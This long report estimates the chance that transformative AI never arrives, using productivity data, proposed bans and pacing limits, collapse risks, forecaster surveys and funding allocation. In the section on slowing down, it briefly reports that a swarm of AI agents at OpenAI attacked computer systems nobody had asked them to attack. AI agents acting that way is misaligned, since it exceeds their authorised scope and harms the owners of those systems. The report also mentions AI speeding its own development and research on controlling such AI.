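Spending on services that only humans are allowed to provide could keep measured growth low. If people spent 90% of their income on such services, which never improved, while output of everything else grew 30% a year, total growth would be 3%. People would still have almost unlimited goods, energy and medical research. The AI would fail the 30% growth test but easily meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

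### What the figures of 2026 can show

Programming is the best place to look for weak links, because AI is very good at it and companies record the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

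This is good evidence that AI can greatly increase the amount of acceptable code, but weaker evidence that it can greatly increase useful output, because the firm had told its staff to double something easy to count. Developers can split one change into two, and a change that nobody reverses may still do little for customers.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A simple weak-link calculation fits these numbers. If coding took about 36% of the time needed to release a program and became 2.8 times as fast, while nothing else sped up, releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%.

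The gap could shrink as AI takes over testing, design and review. Some of the new code may also belong to unfinished projects. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) asks economists in general what people will use the extra productivity for. That is a separate question, and it applies to downloads because users have limited time for new apps, however cheap the apps are to make. But download counts leave out software that a company writes for itself, and they don't measure the improvement when an app replaces a worse one.

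National figures are even harder to interpret. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). This gives little support to predictions of fast growth from AI. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside it proves useful, and AI construction was one reason for the latest upward revision. The Bennett School of Public Policy also notes that broadband helped bring US growth to around 5% in the late 1990s, so one quarter at 4.3% is well within the range of an ordinary boom.

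Output per hour is a better measure of what AI does for workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range over the past two years. So AI had not visibly sped up productivity growth across the economy by the autumn of 2026. It may still have had some effect, because nobody knows what growth would have been without it. We can also learn little from the figure about AI that companies have not yet learned to use.

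Electricity took about forty years to have a clear effect on productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners first replaced their steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. The economic historian Paul David called the process "long-delayed and far from automatic" (quoted in Rinehart 2026, testimony to the US Senate's banking committee).

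If AI follows electricity's schedule, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it is now where electric power was in 1886. Weak productivity figures at this stage are therefore poor evidence that AI will never transform the economy. But the comparison also gives some reason to doubt that it will, because average income still grew at about 2% a year over the long run after electricity raised productivity.

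### How much would have to stay human

Weak links are a much better reason to think AI will change the economy slowly than to think it never will. Williams (2026) similarly argues, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, that the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of the change but not its direction.

A sceptic who argues from weak links that transformative AI will never arrive has to show that a large share of essential work will stay human permanently. If people always had to do half of all tasks, AI might only double or triple output, as a few decades of ordinary growth would. If people had to do only 5%, output would rise at least 20-fold, which is about as much as US income per person has risen in 150 years.

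It may be a long time before economic data show which of these futures is coming. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that will always need people for 3% of its tasks grow at almost the same rate for the next 75 years.

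## Whether humanity could stop building it, or lose the ability to

Transformative AI might never arrive, even if data, chips and economics don't prevent it. Governments might ban it permanently, or a war or pandemic might destroy the industry needed to build it.

### Who wants to slow down

Some of the strongest calls for restraint in late 2026 came from the leading AI companies. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urged developers to improve their models more slowly. He was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). But Amodei wanted to gain perhaps an extra year or two for safety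 work, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made a more specific proposal in November. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects important new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model had already reached 0.732. The company would reach 0.70 in two or three months at its pace since February 2026, or in about seven months at its slower average pace since 2024.

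Such a limit would be hard to apply fairly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token, so the same number would restrict each company differently. Lorica reports Kaplan's warning that companies held back in pretraining would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which the limit would not cover. Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to every word containing one, so its loss would be infinite however capable it was. They think auditors would catch a trick this crude but might miss subtler ones, though they still think the limit would be better than nothing.

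Pachocki's limits would delay AI and set a condition for continuing its development. They would amount to a prohibition only if developers never met the condition and still kept their promise to wait. Developers might fail to meet it for a long time, since Pachocki expects today's main auditing methods to work less well on the coming models. But a company that had waited twenty years would have strong reasons to renegotiate.

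Governments have mostly set conditions too. In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Nothing in it would make a company stop. On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The commitment to human control would be permanent, but it would not rule out transformative AI, because AI could transform the world while people remained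 in charge of it.

Amodei's outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) comes closer to a ban. He proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. This would prohibit one way of building transformative AI and leave slower, human-led research legal. In the same essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Amodei's company profits from that conclusion, but a government that feared a rival would probably reach it too.

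In the November elections, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, in 10 states, on restricting their construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Some measures were temporary moratoriums and others were bans (Williams, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, 2026). In Texas, the incoming governor had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

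These votes can delay construction, but a town can only ban data centres within its own borders. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters' concerns included electricity bills, land use and local control. A company can meet many of those concerns by paying for its own power or building somewhere else. Even a national ban on new data centres would leave existing ones running and would not stop growth abroad. The votes matter more as a sign that a politician could win support by opposing the industry, which any real prohibition would require.

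In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a well-known statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban need not be permanent, because governments could lift it once the work had strong public support and there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe.

### Why a permanent ban is harder than a pause

A pause can work while only a few companies can afford to build the leading models, but a permanent ban has to keep working after the technology becomes cheap. At recent rates, better chips and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. If transformative AI would cost $100 billion to build on the day a ban begins, at that rate it would cost about $100 million after five years and $100,000 after ten. A strict ban would slow research and chip making, so the cost would fall more slowly.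 But even if it halved only every two years, it would fall to about $100 million after twenty years and $100,000 after forty.

As the price falls, more people can afford to break the ban. If five governments could afford to, and each had a 0.2% chance of trying and succeeding in a given year, the ban would have about a 1% chance of failing each year. If 500 governments, companies and criminal groups could afford to, with the same chance each, the ban would have a 63% chance of failing each year.

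A lasting ban would therefore have to keep the price high by restricting research and chips as well as finished models. Otherwise, Larsen and colleagues warn, companies would keep discovering better methods they weren't allowed to use. Someone could leak or steal those methods, and a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly, perhaps almost to where it would have been without the limit. A ban would also have to deal with existing models. If further training after pretraining can turn some of them into superhuman researchers, which Larsen and colleagues find plausible, banning larger pretraining runs would come too late.

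The earlier arithmetic of yearly chances also applies to bans. If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

| Yearly chance that the ban fails | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1%, doubling every 25 years | 2% | about 0% | 0% |
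| 1%, halving every 50 years | 47% | 37% | 37% |

A ban has a real chance of preventing transformative AI forever only if it becomes steadily harder to break. People who grew up under a ban might come to regard building such AI with horror, and inspectors could use today's AI to watch factories, power lines and research. They could begin with the machines that print the most advanced chips, since only ASML makes them. A disaster caused by AI might supply the political will, much as a smaller incident changed Amodei's mind. But enforcement would have to improve faster than the technology became cheaper, in every country and for centuries.

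### Bans that held and bans that broke

Bans on human reproductive cloning are an encouraging precedent for stopping AI development. Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, and dozens of countries have since prohibited cloning people. Nobody has credibly produced a cloned baby, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method two decades after Dolly.

However, few people wanted to clone a human. It was dangerous, most couples who needed help conceiving could use ordinary fertility treatment, and no army or large company stood to gain. Nearly thirty years without a known violation is only modest evidence that the ban will last, because a ban with a 3% chance of failing each year would still last thirty years about 40% of the time.

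A ban can fail once the forbidden technology becomes cheap, as happened with gene editing. Many countries prohibited the creation of genetically edited babies, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two. He had used CRISPR, an editing tool introduced only six years earlier that small laboratories could afford. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Governments break bans when they think their security depends on it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this only in 1992.

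In 1974, by contrast, leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Their colleagues largely complied, safety guidelines replaced the pause within two years, and the research grew into an industry. The proposals from scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic resemble this pause much more than they resemble the ban on cloning.

AI offers both profit and military power, so developers and governments would be far more tempted to break a ban on it than a ban on cloning. For now, violations would be easier to detect than in biology, because a leading developer needs data centres that use as much electricity as a city. But a single violation could do more damage to the ban. The norm against gene-edited babies survived He Jiankui's experiment, whereas a group that built transformative AI could copy it, sell it or use it to change the world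 before anyone restored the ban.

### Whether a collapse would be permanent

*Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable*, a forum post written when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, makes a case that humanity could lose the ability to build AGI. It argues that technology advances only while dedicated people have the time and money to work on it. Most progress towards AGI had come from the United States and Britain, it says, so if both were in decline, progress could slow greatly or stop. The post suggests that halving AI funding could move AGI from 2030 to 2060. Its author was trying to state the opposing side's best case and was not sure that the West was declining.

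The argument looks weaker now that Chinese companies train models only months behind the best American ones. Halving the money also wouldn't cause a thirty-year delay by itself. Spending on AI hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a one-time halving would set it back by about nine months. For a thirty-year delay, the growth in spending would have to stop as well.

Many long setbacks in history were temporary. US output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and was back at its old level by 1937. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, which took more than a century to recover, but Gutenberg was printing books about a hundred years after the plague arrived. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, could delay AI for years, but engineers could rebuild the factories elsewhere.

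A much worse collapse might be permanent. Survivors would have less coal and oil within easy reach than people had at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and they might be too few and too scattered to preserve specialised knowledge. But they would have refined metal from the ruins and explanations in millions of surviving books, and they would know that computers were possible. Getting from farming to computers took roughly 12,000 years the first time, and even if it took that long again, people would still eventually be able to build AI.

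If people always recovered, collapses would delay transformative AI but not prevent it. Suppose each year brings a 3% chance of transformative AI and a 0.5% chance of collapse, and that survivors rebuild in four cases out of five and then face the same odds again. Transformative AI never arrives in about 3% of futures. This matches the earlier example with a 0.1% yearly risk of permanent loss, because only the collapses without recovery affect the final probability, and one fifth of 0.5% is 0.1%.

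In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that engineered pandemics cause human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30, and the chance for nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. The pandemic figure is roughly 0.03% a year, about a third of the 0.1% assumed here. These are one careful person's judgements, and there is no record of past global civilisational collapses to check them against.

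Like any slowdown, a ban that eventually fails leaves more time for a permanent collapse to happen before transformative AI arrives. Suppose a complete ban has a 1% yearly chance of failing, after which the yearly chance of transformative AI returns to 3%. If the yearly risk of permanent collapse is 0.1% throughout, collapse comes before transformative AI in about 12% of futures, compared with 3% without the ban, though campaigners for a ban would be unlikely to count those extra futures as a success.

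### A probability that people can change

The probability that humanity refuses to build transformative AI depends on what governments, companies and voters decide, and their decisions depend partly on what they expect others to do. Expectations can therefore change the probability of refusal, though they could not change a physical limit on AI. If every government assumes that its rivals would never accept a ban, none will propose one, and the assumption will seem to have been correct. War could also stop AI development, and it too depends on leaders' decisions, though they rarely go to war for that purpose.

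A pension fund has almost no influence over whether AI is banned, so it can reasonably treat the chance of a ban as a forecast. That approach doesn't work for the US president, the Chinese leadership or the head of a leading AI company, because the chance depends on what they do next. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and the same reasoning applies to refusing to build it. A president who put the chance of a ban at 5%, and so never raised the subject with China, would help keep that chance low.

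## How likely it is that transformative AI never arrives

Estimating a single probability that transformative AI never arrives requires combining the limits on data, chips, research, robots, the economy and politics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined similar obstacles in 2023, but only for the years up to 2043.

### Ten steps to 2043

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that would have to happen for AI to do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. It estimates the chance of each one, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results.

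| Step | Their estimate | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI exist | 60% | Excellent at mathematics and programming, uneven elsewhere |
| AGI learns faster than people | 40% | Some robots learn a simple task from an hour of robot data |
| AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls about fourfold a year |
| Good, cheap robots | 60% | Reliable at some short tasks, clumsy with humanoid hands |
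| Huge growth in chips and power | 46% | World AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Local votes against data centres, no national halt |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | An incident at OpenAI led to calls for a slower pace |
| No derailment by war | 70% | No war over Taiwan |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | Chip shares fell sharply, but the US economy grew |

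The probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The five technical steps alone multiply to 1.1%, and the five risks of derailment reduce that by more than 60%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to use their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. If, for illustration, the progress of 2026 raises the probabilities of the technical steps to 85%, 80%, 50%, 75% and 70%, and the paper's other estimates stay the same, the product of all the steps is still only about 7%. Either the strict kind of AGI really is that unlikely by 2043, or the method makes almost anything look unlikely.

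In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky is suspicious of estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver had named six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win it.

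Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People underestimate how much the success of earlier stages would change their minds about later ones. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also hesitate to give any stage a 95% or 99% chance, so a long enough list makes anything look improbable. Multiplying the probabilities is still sound when the numbers are right, and one person replying to Yudkowsky recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, did it all the time.

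Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about these traps and said they had allowed for them, but their list still seems to count some doubts twice. They said their 60% for algorithms covered the ability to learn nearly any human task in a realistic time and with a realistic amount of compute, yet learning time and computing cost also appear as separate steps. Similarly, a war over Taiwan would stop the huge growth in chip production, so a world that has achieved that growth has probably already avoided such a war.

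In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a reader objected that cheap AGI and mass production of chips are strongly correlated, and received the reply "Agreed". The correlation isn't a problem if the 46% estimate for chip production already assumes that AGI is cheap. But 46% then looks low, because a machine that could do any job for $25 an hour would create enormous demand for chips.

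Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers another omission more important. AI that automated research would help produce better algorithms, robots and chips, so success at one step would make several others much more likely. He also thinks this definition of AGI is too extreme to be the most useful one to forecast.

The 16% for cost now looks too low. It was based on the view that software and hardware together had to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. At the fourfold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed workload, that would take a little over eight years. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, it would take less than seventeen years, so counting from 2023, the full gain would arrive before 2043. Neither rate is an extreme assumption, though either trend could stop early.

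The forecast was never an argument for "never". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves considered AGI in their strict sense substantially more likely after 2043.

### What the history of research suggests

In 2021, Davidson published priors for when AGI will be built, deliberately ignoring what AI can do. Karnofsky compares the method to estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson's version starts from the fact that nobody has built AGI in any year so far. His central estimates of the chance that AGI is built were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35% for 2100.

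The method gives little support to the view that AGI will never arrive. Suppose, as Davidson did at first, that there is a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Suppose also that, if it is possible, its yearly chance of arriving starts at 1 in 300 in 1956 and falls slowly, as in the earlier example. The chance of seeing no AGI by the end of 2026 is then 81% if AGI is possible and 100% if it is not. By Bayes's rule, seventy years without AGI raise the probability that it is impossible only from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81), or about 12%. The method also leaves out the far stronger evidence of what AI has become able to do since 2021.

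Other outside views contradict each other. A projection Karnofsky cites, based on the whole history of economic growth, gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, while one based on the last two centuries gives growth of a few per cent a year. One can also argue that this century is unlikely to be the most important in history, since there are so many others. Karnofsky replies that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, so this century shouldn't be treated as if it were picked at random. Even if this argument holds, it only makes early arrival less likely, because having more centuries ahead also gives humanity more time to build transformative AI.

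Projections of accelerating progress have failed before. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams, writing in the 1900s, extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded that technological progress would become practically infinite by 2025. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology develops in general, not about AI itself. This fairly describes arguments about the year 2300, but it fits the last two years less well, because several disputes about what AI could do ended when AI systems demonstrated the disputed abilities.

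### Impossible inventions and overdue ones

Believers in AI like to list experts who called something impossible shortly before it happened. In October 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might be one to ten million years away, and the Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine", and the first nuclear reactor started nine years later. There are now similar examples about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in July 2025 former Google head Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict AI's success with open mathematical problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

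Sceptics cite technologies that experts promised but nobody has delivered. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades, but no power station runs on it yet. AI pioneers made similar mistakes. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

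Neither list shows how often such claims are wrong, because people choose the cases after they know the outcome. Books about experts who wrongly called something impossible leave out the experts who were right, such as the French Academy of Sciences, which stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines in 1775. The archive has the opposite fault, since it contains only AI predictions that have failed or are still open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successes, and finds that one of five settled forecasts came true. But it covers "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most.

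The details of the failures are more useful than their number. The claim about perpetual motion rests on a law of physics, and nobody has found a comparable law against machine intelligence. Nearly all the broken promises were about dates. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The archive counts this prediction as false, but a computer did beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

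Some technologies arrive and then change little. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has replaced it, because few people would pay the fares. It is a better precedent for "never" than fusion, because engineers already knew how to build it. But AI has many more uses than a fast aeroplane, and its price is falling.

### What surveys can say about "never"

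A fairer test uses questions written before their answers were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports such a survey, from April and May 2026. Its panel consisted of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of them would agree that AI existed that could outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

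The median expert gave an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100. Assuming that it does, the median arrival date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports tend to omit this assumption when they quote such dates. Multiplying the experts' medians, which is only a rough way to combine them, gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100, no arrival at all and a panel that cannot agree.

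The same panel was more confident about transformation than these dates imply. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, experts gave on average a 24% chance that AI would by 2040 be a "technology of the millennium", on the level of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank even higher, on the level of the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of something at least close to transformative AI, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. Some of the experts evidently expect AI to transform the world before it can do every office job.

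The results of surveys of AI researchers depend even more on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares two questions from a 2023 survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and that every occupation would be automated by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the second was 48 years earlier.

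| Forecast | Event | Not by 2050 | Not by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | about 60% | 20% |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 80% | 25% |
| Experts in the same tournament | The same | 55% | 15% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | just under 50% | not reported |
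| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation automatable | over 50% | over 50% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI that automates science | over 50% | about a third |

None of these figures separates "after 2100" from "never", and some methods exclude "never" from the start. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts fit a continuous probability distribution to the few dates and probabilities each researcher gives, then combine the distributions. The usual distributions eventually reach 100%, so a researcher who thinks AGI may be impossible is counted as expecting it very late.

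### Who has been right so far

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. The median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

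Todd checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, against what happened. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen. Williams notes that in an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

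The boldest forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% after seeing more data in July.

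Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. This suggests that economists and forecasters understand the slow spread of technology better than they understand the growth of AI's abilities, so the case for "never" should rest more on weak links than on ceilings in capability. Still, 18 months is a short test, and the forecasting errors all come from one unusually fast period. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has few settled forecasts to learn from.

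Opinions still varied widely in November 2026. Williams describes one large group that expects AI to automate most AI research within a few years, followed soon by superintelligence and perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. The sceptics he sympathises with expect each of these steps to be slower and less complete. The AI Futures Project is very uncertain about the year but holds in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built". Landgrebe and Smith still believe that general machine intelligence is impossible. Very few people with views between these have published a probability that transformative AI will never arrive.

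### Multiplying and adding

A limit prevents transformative AI forever only if it stops AI below the transformative level and nobody ever finds a way round it. The probability of both is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Suppose there are five limits, each with a 50% chance of stopping AI below that level and, if it does, a 5% chance that nobody ever finds a way round it. Each limit then has a 2.5% chance of preventing transformative AI forever.

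If the limits are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 2.5%. The table varies the second number and keeps the 50% fixed.

| Chance that no way round is ever found | Limits independent | Limits stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 41% | 10% |

The result depends far more on the chance that a limit lasts forever than on the chance that it binds, because the chance that it binds can at most double. Most public debate is about whether the limits bind.

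The obstacles to transformative AI are probably partly correlated. Better research methods would ease shortages of data, chips and robot skills together, and stalled research would make all of them harder to overcome. But a permanent ban or a nuclear war has little to do with whether robots can sense what they are holding.

TFD's *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many possible causes can make almost any outcome look likely. Ten independent reasons for "never" with a 5% chance each give a total of about 40%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. A long list of reasons why transformative AI might never arrive should therefore count for less than its length suggests, as should a long list of steps needed for it to arrive.

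### A probability for each route

The ranges below are this report's judgement, not measurements. They use the broad definition of transformative AI, and each future is counted once, under its main cause.

| Main cause | Not by 2050 | Not by 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI isn't capable enough | 10–20% | 3–8% | 1–3% |
| AI is capable, but the economy changes little | 15–25% | 5–12% | 1–5% |
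| Governments or societies hold it back | 4–8% | 2–5% | 0.5–2% |
| War, pandemic or other collapse | 3–6% | 2–5% | 1–4% |
| **Total** | **32–59%** | **12–30%** | **3.5–14%** |
| Central estimate | about 45% | about 20% | about 8% |

*Capability.* Progress seems to have a 10 to 20% chance of stalling for decades below the transformative level. A permanent stall is much less likely, because the attempted proofs of impossibility have gaps, human brains show that general intelligence can run on 20 watts, and later generations could try methods unlike today's. If 10 to 15% of these long stalls never ended, the chance of a permanent stall would be about 1 to 3%. A much lower estimate would require more confidence about all future science than anyone can have.

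*The economy.* This route deserves a little more weight, because forecasts of slow economic change have held up so far. Over the next 25 years, licensing, habits and physical work could easily keep economic growth ordinary even if machines do most intellectual work. For transformative AI never to arrive, people would have to keep doing roughly half of all essential work permanently, and AI would also have to fail to transform science. The range comes from assuming that both happen in 7 to 20% of the futures in which weak links hold until 2050.

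The refusal scenario requires a worldwide ban strict enough to stop transformative AI, which has perhaps a 10 to 15% chance of ever starting. The ban would then have to become steadily harder to break for centuries. If the chance of that is 5 to 15%, the overall probability of this scenario is about 0.5 to 2%. This estimate is the least stable in the table because a few governments could change it if they decided to.

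*Collapse.* Toby Ord's estimates suggest about a 0.03% yearly risk of permanent catastrophe, and the earlier examples used 0.1%. If transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the catastrophe comes first in 1 to 3% of futures. The upper end of the range is slightly higher than this because AI arrives much more slowly in some futures, which leaves more time for disaster.

The totals add the low ends and the high ends of the ranges for the four causes, so they are wider than they need to be, because all four are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The central estimate of 20% for "not by 2100" matches the panel's figure, but for different reasons. The panel answered before AI's mathematical successes of the autumn, which would justify a lower number. But it forecast what AI will be able to do, and AI will take longer to change the world, which would justify a higher number.

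A stricter definition would raise the figures in every column. Under the test of 30% yearly growth, for example, "never" could easily be several times as likely as the table suggests.

The probability of "never" will also rise with each year that passes without transformative AI, even if nobody discovers a new limit. On the central estimates, it would be about 18% (8 divided by 45) if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2050, and about 40% if it hasn't arrived by 2100.

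## How to divide effort when arrival is uncertain

Governments, foundations and researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone knows whether transformative AI will arrive. Preparing for the wrong outcome would waste money. The best split between the two outcomes depends on how likely each is and on how quickly extra money stops helping.

### Three programmes and two futures

Suppose a foundation can support three programmes. Programme A studies how to control AI that does its own research. Programme B trains inspectors who can test any AI system. Programme C prepares schools and pensions for another century of ordinary growth. The values below are illustrative.

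| Programme | Value if transformative AI arrives | Value if it never arrives | Expected value at a 10% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 0.8 |

If each extra dollar achieves as much as the one before, the whole budget should go to A when the chance of "never" is below 40%, to B when it is between 40% and 75%, and to C when it is above 75%.

Doubt about whether transformative AI will arrive is not by itself a reason to split the money. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, always betting on heads wins 90% of the bets, while betting on tails one time in ten to reflect the doubt wins only 82%.

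Splitting money between programmes makes sense when returns diminish. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of a programme's budget adds the same amount of value, so the gain from one more dollar is proportional to the programme's expected value divided by its current budget. Between A and C alone, if their budgets are equal, an extra dollar does about eleven times as much good in A as in C. Moving money from C to A narrows the gap, which closes when A has 9/(9 + 0.8), or about 92%, of their combined budget and C has 8%. With B included, the shares are 57% for A, 38% for B and 5% for C.

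Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* why returns to this sort of research may be roughly logarithmic. Nobody knows how hard the problems are, even to within a factor of ten. If a problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000, the 90 researcher-years after the first 10 add as much chance of success as the next 900.

The right probability depends on how long the work will stay useful. For a pension reform that matters only until 2050, it is the chance that transformative AI does not arrive by then, which was 45% in the earlier central estimate.

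| Chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive | C's share, constant returns | C's share, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (low estimate for "never") | 0% | 3% |
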